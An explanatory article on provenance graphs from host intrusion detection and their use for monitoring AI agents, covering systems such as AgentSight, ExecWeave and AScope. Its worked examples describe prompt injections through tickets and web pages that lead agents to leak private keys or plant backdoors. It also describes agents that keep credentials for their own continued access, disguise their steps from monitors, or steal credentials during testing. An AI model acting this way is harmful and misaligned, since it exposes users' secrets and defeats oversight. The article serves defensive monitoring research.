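# Provenance Graphs for Monitoring AI Agents: Lessons from Host Intrusion Detection

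## Host intrusion detection, provenance graphs and AI agents

A provenance graph records what happened on a computer. Its nodes are things such as running programs, files and network addresses, and its edges are the recorded interactions between them, each with a direction and a time. Since the early 2000s, security researchers have used these graphs to look for signs of a break-in and, afterwards, to work out how the intruder got in and what they changed. This work is part of host intrusion detection, which monitors activity on a machine (the "host") rather than traffic between machines. Since 2025, researchers have also built provenance graphs for AI agents, which are language models that work on tasks by running commands, reading files and querying services.

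### From audit log to graph

To open a file or contact another machine, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. An audit log is a running list of these requests, and both Windows and Linux can keep one without extra software. *KAIROS* (Cheng, Lv and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector of the same name that works from such logs and uses nine kinds of event. A process (a running program) can start, close or clone another process. It can open, read, write or execute a file, and it can send or receive data through a socket, the endpoint of a network connection. Each entry also includes some identifying detail, such as the file's path or the addresses at both ends of the connection. The log does not record what happens inside a program as it moves data around its own memory.

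*Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual formal definition of a provenance graph. An event is a quadruple ⟨u, v, t, o⟩, in which a subject u performs an operation o on an object v at time t. The graph is G = (S, O, E), where S, O and E are the collections of subjects, objects and events. Subjects and objects are nodes, events are edges, and two nodes can have many edges between them. Two events (u₁, v₁, t₁) and (u₂, v₂, t₂) are causally dependent if v₁ = u₂ and t₁ < t₂, which means that the object of the first event is the subject of the second, later event. This is a weak condition, and Li and colleagues point out that two events can meet it even though no data or control passed between them.

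For tracing, the arrows have to follow the influence. A write therefore points from the process to the file, and a read points from the file to the process. Take a graph with six nodes: an outside network address, a web server, a shell (a program that runs commands), a file named `update`, the process that results from running that file, and the machine's login program. The log contains five steps:

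- 09:00: the web server receives data from the outside address.
- 09:01: the web server starts the shell.
- 09:02: the shell writes the file `update`.
- 09:03: `update` runs as a process.
- 09:04: that process overwrites the login program.

An administrator notices the unfamiliar file. Backward tracing looks for everything that could have influenced it, and leads from `update` to the shell, then to the web server, and then to the outside address. This shows the administrator which vulnerability to fix. At each step, the search leaves out events that happened too late to have affected the file. If the web server receives another message at 09:10, for example, the trace excludes it because the file was written at 09:02. To find what needs repair, the administrator traces forward to everything the file influenced, which here means the new process, then the login program, and then every session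 opened through the altered program.

A provenance-based detector searches these graphs for signs of intrusion, either by matching known attack patterns or by learning normal behaviour and flagging departures from it. The advantage of a graph over a flat log is that it connects events that often look innocent on their own. *Provenance-based Intrusion Detection* (Han, Pasquier and Seltzer, 2018) gives the example of an insider who wants to steal documents from a server he controls. His script gathers the documents, which may be allowed, and later something sends data to another machine, which may also be allowed. The graph exposes him by linking the gathering and the sending in one chain of processes, files and sockets.

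### Where the method came from

Provenance originally meant the documented origin and ownership of a work of art, and database researchers borrowed the word for the history of a piece of data. The use of provenance against intruders goes back to BackTracker, which Samuel King and Peter Chen built at the University of Michigan in 2003. BackTracker logged system calls using a modified Linux kernel. Given a suspicious file or process, it drew a graph of the events that had led to it. Its default rules left out some sources of noise. For example, the Linux login program reads and writes a file that lists who is logged in, which makes every new login appear to depend on every earlier one.

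Two years later, King, Mao and colleagues extended BackTracker to trace forward as well as backward, and across several machines, in *Enriching intrusion alerts through multi-host causality*. They released a modified version of the Slapper worm among four web servers busy with ordinary traffic, which alone produced 95,943 objects and 1,628,937 events. Backward tracing from an alert on one of the inner machines reached the one server that faced the internet, and forward tracing from that server found the other two infections. The test was small and used a worm whose pattern suited the tracing rule, but it showed that an alert on one machine could uncover a whole outbreak.

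Meanwhile, provenance recording improved. *A Comprehensive Survey on the State-of-the-art Data Provenance Approaches for Security Enforcement* (Alam and Wang, 2021) describes how the earliest recorders, such as PASS, intercepted system calls and so missed short-lived things like shared memory and messages between processes. Hi-Fi, from 2012, moved the recording to the points inside the Linux kernel where the system decides whether to allow an access. It ran from early start-up until shutdown, which researchers call whole-system capture. A successor, LPM, placed 170 such recording points. Pasquier, Moyer and colleagues (2017) presented CamFlow in *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture*, partly because two of them had worked on PASS and LPM and had given up trying to keep that code working with new versions of Linux. CamFlow creates a new node for a file or process each time information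 flows into it, so a file becomes a series of versions and no chain of causes can loop back on itself.

Most of the public data came from *Transparent Computing*, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. It targeted advanced persistent threats, intruders who work slowly inside a network and can stay hidden for years because each of their actions blends into the background. Its stated aim was to connect activities that are "individually legitimate but collectively indicate malice or abnormal behavior". *DARPA Transparent Computing Program Data Release* (Keromytis, 2018) describes the third of the programme's five exercises, held in April 2018. Several teams each installed their own recorder on a separate machine. Scripts first generated harmless activity, and then a hired attack team took over the test network while this activity continued. The attackers worked roughly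 nine to five on weekdays so that the defending teams could have people watching. DARPA released the recordings together with the attack team's own account of what it had done, and warned that the data were "practically guaranteed to be imperfect". The last exercise, in 2019, ran for ten days on Windows and Ubuntu machines, according to FKIE-CAD, a German security research group that catalogues such datasets.

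Cheng and colleagues describe an attack from the 2018 data in which an intruder enters through a flaw in the Firefox browser, installs several programs, waits a few days, and then uses the machine's mail program to scan the rest of the network. The log has 32.4 million entries, of which about 3,119, or roughly one in ten thousand, belong to the attack. Real networks produce even larger logs. Li and colleagues cite an estimate of 70 petabytes a year for a bank with 20,000 machines.

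### Agents, harnesses and action histories

A language model only produces text. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus software that gives it tools and lets it choose among actions. Engineers usually call this software the harness.

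*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what the harness does in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness sends the model the user's request, instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request for an action such as running a command, reading a file or querying a service. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. This loop can repeat hundreds of times before the model produces a final answer.

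Every round adds text to the conversation, but the model's context window limits how much text it can take into account when it produces its next output. When the conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, including an encrypted one that preserves the model's understanding of the earlier conversation. The model then works from this list, so anyone who wants to reconstruct why it did something needs both the original text and the list.

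An agent's action history is the record of its prompts, messages, tool calls and results, and of the effects of those calls on the system. The effects matter because an agent's account of its work can be wrong. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. For example, a flight-booking agent might end its transcript by telling the user that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. The harness normally logs the prompts, messages, tool calls and results, while the operating system logs the effects on the system. A graph that joins the two logs is called a cross-layer graph.

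*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers record agent runs, adds retrieved documents, memory operations and messages between agents to the list. Its graph has one set of nodes for pieces of information and another for steps of work. The survey also stresses that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, a distinction with no real counterpart in a graph of files and processes. A path from a document to an action is therefore evidence that the document may have played a part, but little evidence of whether the action was reasonable.

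Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a support ticket. The agent fetches the ticket, reads a private key file (the secret half of a credential that lets its holder log in to a server), makes a web request to an outside address, and then gives the user a good summary.

The audit log records that a process opened the key file and then sent data through a socket. The harness log contains the user's request, the text of the ticket, the tool calls and whatever the model wrote about its reasons. A backward trace from the web request reaches the agent, the key file, the ticket and the user. A forward trace from the key file reaches the agent and the outside address. This graph is easy to draw, but it is harder to establish whether the request included the key, and harder still to establish why the agent opened the file.

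### Three sources of harm

Someone may have hijacked the agent by adding a line to the ticket that tells any AI reading it to fetch the key and send it away. Prompt injection means planting text in material that an agent reads to steer it away from its user's task. NIST defines agent hijacking as an attacker inserting malicious instructions into data that an agent may take in, causing the agent to do something harmful.

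It could also be an honest mistake. The ticket might report a failed login, so the agent opens the key file to check its format and then calls a public status page to see whether the server is up. Anthropic (2026), in a submission to NIST, gives similar examples. A user tells an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a particular person, meaning only the emails that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes every email that fits either. Another agent, which has no access to email, passes on a message by editing a calendar invitation. Both agents stay within the permissions their users gave them, and no attacker is involved.

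Or the agent may be acting on its own aims. The ticket is clean and the agent has understood the request, but it takes the key for its own use, such as keeping its access after the task ends. NIST's notice lists uncompromised models that pursue misaligned objectives as a separate risk from attacks and deliberately planted backdoors.

Real incidents can be hard to classify. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the company had found the three incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 recorded test runs. OpenAI had disclosed a similar case days earlier. According to Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026), models stole login credentials and uploaded malware to legitimate code repositories while trying to complete their developers' security tests, with safeguards deliberately relaxed. No outsider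 steered them. A log of a model's actions may not contain the facts about the model needed to tell whether it mistook the limits of the task or acted on something closer to an aim of its own.

Host detectors were designed to catch intruders. Cheng and colleagues assume an attacker who takes control of a machine, for instance through a software flaw, and then installs a way to get back in. Such an attack tends to leave a foreign entry point in the graph, and often programs that the machine has never run before. The agent in the ticket example leaves neither. It runs under a valid account, inside a harness that its owner installed, and it may have permission both to read the file and to make the web request. Anthropic makes a related complaint about NIST's guidance on security incidents, where all seven illustrative examples begin with the words "an attacker".

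A hijacked agent most resembles a conventional intrusion, because there is an outsider and a backward trace can in principle reach the text that outsider wrote. But the outsider gets in through a document the user told the agent to read, and in an audit log, reading a poisoned ticket looks just like reading a clean one. After an honest mistake, there is no outsider to find, and the trace leads back to the user's own request. An analyst must still judge whether the user would have agreed to the route the agent took. When an agent acts on its own aims, the trace also leads back to an innocent request, and the agent may have reason to make its steps look ordinary. The closest precedent in the older literature is probably Han and colleagues' document thief, who had legitimate control of the server from the beginning.

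### Scoring a detector

Three measures recur in the evidence. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags.

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 sessions, of which 10 are harmful. A detector flags 20 sessions, 8 of them harmful and 12 harmless. Its precision is 8/20, or 40%, its recall is 8/10, or 80%, and its false positive rate is 12/990, or about 1.2%. If the agent instead completes 100,000 sessions, of which 10 are still harmful, and the detector's recall and false positive rate stay the same, it raises about 1,212 false alarms alongside its 8 correct ones, and its precision drops below 1%. Harm is rare in most real settings, so most of a detector's warnings can be false even when its false positive rate is low.

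The scores also depend on what counts as a case, which could be a single event, a process or a whole session. Han and colleagues warn that labelling is difficult because the graph of an attacked machine consists mostly of benign activity, and a healthy machine produces unusual errors that are not attacks. Precision and recall can therefore mislead when researchers use them to compare systems.

Four problems have shaped work on provenance-based detectors. In dependency explosion, recorded possible causes multiply until almost everything appears to depend on almost everything before it. Slow attacks are spread over long periods or many sessions, so that no short stretch looks alarming. In mimicry, an attacker makes harmful behaviour resemble what a detector has learned to treat as normal. Alert fatigue occurs when people become less attentive because they receive more warnings than they can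 check, most of them false or minor.

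## Turning an agent's action history into a graph

Each run of an AI agent leaves records in both the harness log and the operating system's log. Suppose a user tells an agent to find and fix a bug in the login code. The system log contains several file reads, then the start of a compiler, then the start of a test program, with no mention of a bug. The harness log contains the user's instruction, the model's replies and the commands the model requested, but it doesn't show which files the compiler opened.

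*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this the semantic gap. In its main example, an agent told to tidy up some code searches the web for documentation, reads a page with a planted instruction, and adds a backdoor to the code. The harness logs a successful call to a tool that runs scripts, and the operating system logs a shell writing to a file. Both entries are correct, but they could have looked the same if the agent had only tidied the code.

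The harness log also does not prove that a command ran, as *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) points out. The system log identifies processes, not agents. A sub-agent, which another agent starts to handle part of a task, may share a process with its parent, and two agents may run the same program at the same time. Building a single graph therefore requires collecting both logs and working out which entries belong together.

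### Rebuilding sessions from local files

The simplest way to collect an agent's action history is to read what its software already stores. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system of the same name that Uber runs on its employees' MacBooks. Once an hour, a small program called the sensor reads the databases and cache files where three coding tools (Cursor, Cline and Claude Code) store their conversations, then matches the scattered entries to rebuild each session in order. Each run takes 0.182 seconds on average.

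A rebuilt session contains the user's prompts, the reasoning the model wrote between steps, and the tool calls with their arguments and results. It also lists the installed software packages and the agent's MCP servers. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard interface that Anthropic introduced in late 2024 for connecting agents to tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through it. Li, Hu and colleagues show why the prompts matter with a case much like the support ticket described earlier. Without the user's request for a summary, ordinary security software on the laptop would have nothing to compare the agent's actions with.

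The sensor may miss parts of the causal chain from prompt to outcome, so their claim that it captures the full chain is too strong. Its evidence of what a command did is the result the coding tool saved, which may omit a file that the command opened without reporting it. The saved reasoning is the model's own account and may leave out what actually led to the action.

Reading files after the fact is also slow. Uber found that credentials had often left the company by the time an alert appeared, so it added hooks, a feature that Cursor and Claude Code released in late 2025. A hook is a separate program that the coding tool runs at a fixed point in the agent's loop, and it can inspect, change or block what passes through. Uber's hook scans each prompt for passwords and keys before the tool sends it. Uber uses hooks for urgent cases and the hourly sensor for a fuller history.

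Uber could instead have used a gateway, a server that sits between the agent and the services it uses and copies the traffic in both directions. Li, Hu and colleagues concede that a gateway is easier to build, but they give three reasons against it. The coding tools would need changes to route their traffic through it. It does not work with streaming responses, in which the model's answer arrives piece by piece. It also doesn't capture local context, such as which packages are installed on the machine. A gateway between an agent and its tools may also receive a tool call without the prompt that led to it. They suggest fixing this by adding a field to MCP for the agent's software to send the original prompt and the reasoning with every call.

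### Recording at the kernel and the network

AgentSight doesn't rely on the agent's software to log its own actions. Zheng and colleagues argue that agent frameworks change often, but every agent has to go through the kernel to act on the machine and through the network to reach a remotely hosted model. AgentSight records at these two boundaries using eBPF, which runs small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel.

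One set of probes attaches to the functions that encrypt and decrypt network traffic, and copies the unencrypted prompts and responses. Another set records new processes, file openings and network connections. A machine produces many of these events, so a filter in the kernel passes on only those from the agent's process or its descendants.

AgentSight then joins the two streams in three ways. It traces which process started which, so if the agent starts a shell and the shell starts a compiler, it attributes the compiler's actions to the agent. It links a model's response to the system events that follow within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds. It also matches content, such as a file name that appears in the response and again in a system call. A second language model reads the joined record and explains anything suspicious in it.

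In one test, the researchers told an agent to download and build a program whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model classified the agent's actions as inconsistent with its stated goal. Across three programming tasks, each run three times with and without AgentSight, recording added only 0.4% to 4.9% to the running time.

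Zheng and colleagues write that their clues "definitively establish causal relationships" between intentions and system events. That is true at most of ancestry, which is a record of which process started which. Timing and matching content provide good guesses, but timing can mislead when several sub-agents work at once, because replies and commands from different agents can easily fall within the same half second.

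### Leaving some links out

Wong and Chen acknowledge that AgentSight had already combined the agent's reports with the machine's events, and they focus on how far to trust the links between them. ExecWeave keeps the two kinds of record in separate files and builds the graph from both. It labels each edge with its source, whether the software observed or inferred it, and whether it represents a cause.

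ExecWeave can also link a command in the harness log to a process in the system log, using a strict rule. Let s be the command and K(s) the set of observed processes that could match it. The link φ(s) is then:

φ(s) = r, if K(s) contains exactly one process r
φ(s) = ⊥ (no link), otherwise

To find K(s), ExecWeave searches the three seconds after the command, stopping early if the tool call finishes or another command follows. A process matches if its program name or arguments fit the command. If two processes match, ExecWeave draws no edge, because Wong and Chen think blaming the wrong agent can do more harm than leaving the process unattributed. Even when only one process matches, ExecWeave labels the edge as inferred and non-causal.

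The rule still fails when the true process is missing from the log and a single wrong one remains. Wong and Chen built such a case, and ExecWeave drew the wrong link. Processes can be missing because ExecWeave's portable collector takes snapshots at intervals and can miss anything that starts and ends between two of them. When Wong and Chen ran a process that lasted about 16 milliseconds, the collector recorded it in 18 of 30 trials with snapshots every 20 milliseconds, and in none of 30 with snapshots every 500 milliseconds. The collector also increased running time by a median of 62% on the longest workload and 409% on the shortest.

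On Linux, a stronger collector records supported file and network calls as they happen and identifies the process behind each one. Neither collector tracks which bytes moved where. ExecWeave was tried with a real agent framework only once, in a run with four model requests that produced a graph of 60 nodes and 61 edges. On the constructed cases, a much simpler matching rule did as well as the full one. ExecWeave is therefore better evidence that joining the records is difficult than that its matching method is good.

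### AScope from log to alert

AScope goes further and turns the joined graph into alerts. *Beyond Input Guardrails* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes its design for multi-agent systems, in which agents with different roles pass work to one another. The version submitted in March 2026 uses the name MAScope, which a later version shortens to AScope. *Abstracting and Tracking Semantic Flow among Agents for Threat Detection* (Wei, Shen and colleagues), a poster for the NDSS 2026 security conference, also uses the name MAScope. The poster and the paper describe the same system. They use the same example of a stolen key, and the poster's four authors are all among the paper's five. The poster's simpler design looks like an earlier stage of the system.

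An event in AScope is a tuple e = (l, s, r, o, t), where l is the layer, s the subject, r the relation, o the object and t the time. Apart from the order, this is the usual event of host intrusion detection with the layer added. The poster's version has no layer. The graph G = {e₁, ..., eₙ} is the collection of all events, of which there are five types:

| Layer | Subject | Object | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
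| Agent | Agent | Agent | invoke, respond |
| Agent | Agent | Process | start, end |
| Kernel | Process | Process | start, end |
| Kernel | Process | File | read, write |
| Kernel | Process | Network address | send, receive |

The second row connects the graph's agent and kernel layers. When an agent runs a command, the agent layer records that the agent started a process, and the kernel layer records what the process did next. AScope matches the process across the two layers by lining up the timestamps and converting the names in the two logs to a common form. The poster lists process numbers, file paths and network socket addresses as the shared identifiers. This matching is open to the same ambiguity that Wong and Chen's rule guards against.

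Much of the agent layer is ordinary prose, so AScope next uses a language model to pick out sensitive items from the text. The model must choose from a fixed hierarchy of categories, such as credentials, personal details, system configuration and code. Each item y gets a score s(y) between 0 and 1. The score starts from a base value for the category and rises if, for example, the item looks like a random key or sits in a protected folder. In the later version of the paper, Wei and colleagues set the base values by rating samples by hand and averaging the ratings. The averages were 0.96 for passwords, 0.93 for keys, 0.68 for contact details and 0.57 for network settings.

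The weight of an event combines these scores:

w(e) = (sum of s(y) over the items in the event) × α × (1 + β × u)

Here α depends on the type of event, u is 1 if the destination is not on a list of trusted addresses and 0 if it is, and β sets the size of the penalty. The hand ratings gave α as 0.79 for reading or writing a file, 0.78 for network traffic, 0.57 for starting or ending a process and 0.31 for messages between agents. Before any adjustment for context, reading a key file has a weight of 0.93 × 0.79, or about 0.73. A message between agents that contains the same key has a weight of about 0.29. If β were 0.5, sending the key to an unknown address would have a weight of about 1.09. An event in which the model finds nothing sensitive has a weight of 0, so the later steps depend heavily on the model's first reading of the text.

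AScope then rebuilds the paths that end at a chosen node, such as an outside address. A path is a series of events in time order, each depending on the one before. Its score is the sum of its events' weights, with a discount for older events. The highest-scoring paths go to a supervisor, another language model, which checks each against three policies.

Intent consistency concerns whether the path fits the user's task. At the start of a session, a model uses the user's request and the agent's declared plan to write a short specification of the allowed goals, the resources they require and any explicit limits. The supervisor then looks for actions outside this specification. Because the agent helps set the standard it is checked against, this arrangement is weak if the agent is pursuing its own aims.

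Under data flow confidentiality, the supervisor looks for sensitive items that reach an untrusted destination. In the later version, an item is sensitive if it scores at least 0.7. But a path from a file containing a key to an outside address shows only that the key could have travelled along it. Wong and Chen say the same of their own graphs, in which a file access and a network connection in the same run do not prove that any data leaked.

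A node with low privileges violates the third policy, control flow integrity, when it acts on a node with higher privileges, such as when an ordinary user's process starts an administrator's tool. A language model estimates these privilege levels from details such as the user account and the parent process. The poster's third policy is instead role compliance, which requires an agent to keep to its assigned job. An agent assigned to fetch data would violate it by running a script. The later paper keeps part of this idea in an example where AScope raises a control flow alert because an assistant agent unexpectedly uses a shell to contact an outside address.

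In the poster's example, a web agent downloads a configuration document containing planted instructions. A code agent uses the document to update a script, and a third agent runs the updated script, which reads a private key and sends it to an outside server. Each agent has done roughly what its role requires, but the rebuilt path links their actions through the two files, from the download to the outside server. The supervisor raises alerts for both intent and confidentiality.

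### What an edge means

AScope's nodes are agents, processes, files and network addresses. It has no nodes for prompts, decisions or documents that aren't files, and stores their text as a property of events and nodes. An investigator who traces a leak backwards may therefore reach the address of a ticket service and have to read the attached text to find the sentence that caused the leak.

Agent-BOM, by contrast, leaves out low-level system events. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) names it after the software bill of materials, an inventory of a program's components. One layer of the graph contains components that persist between runs, such as models, prompts, tools and long-term memory. The other contains a run's outside inputs, goals, context, reasoning, decisions, actions and observations. An auditor who suspects that an agent was hijacked starts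 at the goal node, traces back to see whether the goal came from an untrusted document, and traces forward to see whether it led to a harmful action.

This suits questions about why an agent acted, but a goal or a decision is harder to record than a file access. No system call marks when a model decides something, so software has to identify the decision from the surrounding text. Li, Zhang and colleagues also assume that the collection software is secure and records faithfully.

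The proposals differ even more in their edges. Agent-BOM has separate edge types for *transitions to*, *flows to* and *influences*. These roughly mean that one step happened after another, that one thing supplied data to another, and that one thing influenced a decision, which are easy to confuse. In their survey of agent provenance, Wang and colleagues define nine relations and are stricter about what counts as one.

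The graph has no edges that mean only "happened next". Each node's timestamp already gives the order, and an extra edge would suggest a connection where there may be none. If an agent reads a key file and then fetches a weather report, the order is no evidence that the two steps are related.

Three of their relations describe how information moves. *Use* means that a step took something as input, *generate* means that a step produced it, and *derive* means that one piece of content is a transformed version of another. The harness can log the first two directly. If the text of a ticket was in the context window when the model produced a command, the model used the ticket. *Derive* is a stronger claim because it requires comparing the contents. A web request that contains the key derives from the key file, but a request merely sent after the agent read the file may not.

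Wang and colleagues use *depend on* for the relation between a decision and something that influenced it. Claiming such influence means claiming that things would have gone differently without it. To test whether a line in a ticket caused an agent to open a key file, an investigator can remove the line and run the task again. One rerun proves little because a model may act differently each time, so the investigator needs to compare how often the agent opens the file with and without the line. An ordinary log doesn't contain this comparison, so these edges are always inferred. The exception is the cause that starts a step, which they call *trigger*. If the harness automatically launches the agent whenever a new ticket arrives, it can log that cause directly.

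An agent's explanation of its own behaviour is even weaker evidence. Wang and colleagues label edges based on such explanations "declared", because a model can cite a passage it did not use or act on a stored memory it never mentions. They want every edge to show whether the software logged it, somebody inferred it or the agent declared it. A single accuracy figure for the whole graph would mix facts with judgements. Assigning blame takes judgement, since a log can show that a sub-agent sent a message but not that the outcome would have been different without it.

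### The support ticket as a cross-layer graph

These distinctions can be applied to the support ticket. Suppose that the ticket sits in a hosted service. The agent fetches it, runs a script through its shell tool and posts its summary as a comment on the ticket. The script opens the private key file and contacts the outside address. The two logs then contain the following:

| Step | Harness log | Operating-system log |
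|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a summary | The request | Nothing that identifies it |
| The agent fetches the ticket | The call and the ticket's text | Traffic with the service's address |
| The agent runs the script | The command and any printed output | A new process and its parent |
| The script opens the key file | Nothing, unless the script prints it | The process and the file's path |
| The script contacts the outside address | Nothing, unless the script prints it | The process and the address |
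| The agent posts the comment | The call and the service's reply | Traffic with the service's address |
| The service emails the comment to a customer | Nothing | Nothing |

An investigator who has only the harness log sees that a user asked for a summary and that the agent fetched a ticket, ran a script and produced a good summary. The theft of the key could be missing. The system log records the script opening a key file and contacting an unfamiliar address. This is alarming, but from that log alone the investigator can't tell whether the user asked for it, or even that the traffic with the ticket service was about a ticket.

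The cross-layer graph joins the two at the third step, where the agent's command and the new process are the same event. The backward path from the outside address runs through the script to the agent, then to the ticket and the user's request. Some edges on this path have stronger evidence than others. The system log records that the script opened the key file and contacted the address, and the harness log records that the model had the ticket's text. The link between the command and the process comes from matching the two logs, and ExecWeave would have omitted that link if a second copy of the script had started within the same three seconds. Neither log tracks the bytes, so it is unknown whether the script's request to the address contained the key. That the ticket led the agent to run the script is an inference, and testing it requires the repeated runs described above.

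AScope would probably raise two alerts for this path, one because a summary does not require a private key and one because a path leads from the key to an untrusted address. It might well raise the same two alerts for the honest mistake described earlier, if the public status page was missing from the trusted list. To tell these cases apart, an analyst would have to read the ticket and find out what the request contained.

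Neither log covers the last row of the table. When the agent posts its comment, the system log shows only more traffic with an address that the agent had already contacted for a good reason. The harness log adds the text of the comment and the service's reply. The service then handles the comment on somebody else's machines. Wong and Chen draw the same boundary for remote MCP servers and hosted models, where local records show that a call left the machine but not what happened at the other end. If the comment contained something private, only the ticket service's records could show who received it, and an investigator would have to get them from the company that runs the service.

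## Dependency explosion: too many possible causes

A backward trace through the support ticket's small graph reaches only a few possible causes, but on a busy machine a trace can reach thousands. An operating-system log records what a process reads and writes, but not how the process uses the data in between. An analyst who wants to miss nothing therefore has to assume that every output may depend on every earlier input. This assumption does little harm for a program that does one job and exits. But a browser or mail server may run for weeks and handle thousands of unrelated requests. The assumption then ties each request to all those before it, a problem researchers call dependency explosion.

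### How the links multiply

Li and colleagues state in their survey of provenance graphs that a process with m inputs and n outputs has up to m × n possible flows between them. Suppose a browser receives 200 inputs and writes 50 files. If all the inputs arrive before the first file, there are 200 × 50 = 10,000 possible links. If four new inputs arrive before each file, the order of events rules out about half of these and leaves 5,100. Suppose also that each file really came from only the four inputs just before it. Then only 200 links are true, and at least 96% of the links in the graph are false. Splitting the browser's run into 50 units of work, each with four inputs and one output, leaves exactly those 200.

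Shared files cause the same problem. *Combating Dependence Explosion in Forensic Analysis Using Alternative Tag Propagation Semantics*, by Hossain, Sheikhi and Sekar, gives the example of a Linux shell's command history file. Every shell reads and writes this file, so each new shell appears to depend on all the earlier ones. A trace picks up more false causes at each such file or process it passes through.

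*High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, by Lee, Zhang and Xu, describes a realistic case in which a user visited 11 websites and viewed 14 emails over 29 minutes. One email linked to a malicious page, from which Firefox downloaded a trojan, a harmful program in disguise. A backward trace from the trojan reached Firefox and then 225 network connections, any of which could have supplied the file. The trace also reached the mail program and, through it, every email the user had received.

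The obvious shortcut is to pick the connection closest in time to the download, but this was a harmless connection to Google. Firefox hands file writing to a separate thread that may get to it much later, and 21 harmless connections were active in the meantime. Another shortcut, from an older system called TASER, cuts a program's run at each network read. This made the graph smaller, but it also cut the trail to the malicious email. Lee and colleagues' own system, BEEP, kept the trail and very little else:

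| Method | Processes | Files | Communication channels | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary audit log | 51 | 15 | 251 | 354 |
| Cutting at each network read | 50 | 14 | 39 | 145 |
| BEEP | 10 | 2 | 6 | 23 |

### Why a smaller log doesn't help

Dependency explosion is a separate problem from the size of audit logs, which can reach gigabytes per machine per day. Hossain, Wang and colleagues address only the size in *Dependence-Preserving Data Compaction for Scalable Forensic Analysis*. Their method removes a log entry if every backward and forward trace would give the same result without it. For example, a hundred reads of the same network connection may need only one entry. The method reduced the number of events by a factor of 7 on average, and by a factor of 9.2 with a weaker guarantee that covers only the usual investigation, which traces back to the point of entry and then forward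 to the damage.

This saves storage and speeds up searches. But an analyst who traced the trojan through the compacted log would still find 225 connections, because the guarantee covers false links as well as true ones.

BEEP instead adds about 12% to the log, because it also records where one piece of work ends and the next begins. But in three case studies, its graphs were on average 41 times smaller than those from the ordinary log.

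### Splitting a process into units of work

Lee and colleagues looked at 94 long-running Linux programs, from web servers to video players, and found that all of them were built around loops that wait for an event, handle it and wait again. BEEP relies on this structure and treats one pass through such a loop as a unit.

BEEP first runs the program on training inputs to find the loops. It also looks for places where one unit hands work to another, such as a browser tab putting a file in a queue for writing. BEEP then modifies the program to report the start and end of each unit and each handover. An investigator can then link an output only to inputs to its own unit or to units that passed work to it. BEEP does not need the program's source code, and it slows programs by less than 1.4%. This figure excludes the Linux audit system that BEEP relies on, which can slow a machine by up to 43%,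 according to *ProTracer* (Ma, Zhang and Xu, 2016).

ProTracer keeps BEEP's units but records much less. When a unit reads a file or receives data, ProTracer logs nothing and gives the unit a label naming the source. A unit that has received data from two addresses has two labels. When the unit writes a file or sends data, ProTracer logs the event with the labels, and any unit that later reads the file gets those labels too. In tests lasting over three months, this produced about 13 megabytes of log a day and slowed servers by less than 7% on average.

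These savings depend on splitting processes into units. Hossain, Wang and colleagues point out that in an unsplit process, each write could have a label for every earlier read. The browser with 200 inputs and 50 outputs would need 250 entries in an ordinary log but up to 10,000 labels in ProTracer's, which would use extra storage to record the false links.

A loop can also be the wrong unit. In *MPI*, Ma, Zhai and colleagues, who included everyone behind BEEP and ProTracer, found that Firefox goes through its loop for each scroll and mouse movement. Five minutes of browsing in 11 tabs produced a graph with thousands of nodes. Incomplete training was also a weakness. The researchers had not used the "back" button in their training runs, so a chain of causes broke at a page where the user had clicked it.

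MPI therefore requires a developer to mark the data structure that represents a task, such as a browser tab or a file being downloaded. It then finds everywhere in the code that the program switches between tasks and inserts the reports automatically. Most programs needed only two or three marks. An investigator can split the same run by tab or by website, depending on the question. MPI needs the source code and someone who understands it. In *autoMPI*, Alhanahnah, Ma and colleagues later worked on automating the marking.

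All three systems require changes to the software they monitor, and a large company may run hundreds of applications. Hossain, Sheikhi and Sekar saw no sign that any vendor was considering building fine-grained tracking into the software it ships. In *After the Breach*, a survey of attack investigation, Rao (2024) also faults these systems for needing user interaction or kernel modifications, or for working only on particular operating systems.

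### Tags that weaken and paths that drop out

MORSE, the system that Hossain, Sheikhi and Sekar built, works from ordinary audit logs and leaves the programs alone. It gives each process and file an integrity score from 0 to 1, and treats anything below 0.5 as suspicious. (A second score tracks confidentiality in a similar way.) Let s be the score of a process that MORSE considers benign and x the score of a file. The main rules are:

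reading: s becomes min(s, x)
writing: x becomes min(s + a, x)
as time passes: s becomes max(s, d × s + (1 − d) × 0.75)

The attenuation parameter a weakens suspicion each time a benign process passes it on. The decay parameter d, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly suspicion fades over time.

Suppose that a is 0.2 and d is 0.5, and that a browser reads from an address with a score of 0.1. The browser's score drops to 0.1. If it immediately writes to a trusted file, that file's score drops from 1 to 0.3. A second benign program that reads the file also drops to 0.3. If it then writes to another trusted file, that file drops only to 0.5 and still counts as benign. The browser's score recovers to about 0.43 after one period and 0.59 after two, when MORSE treats its data as benign again.

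A process running suspicious code gets no such leniency. Its score never recovers, and it passes on its suspicion at full strength.

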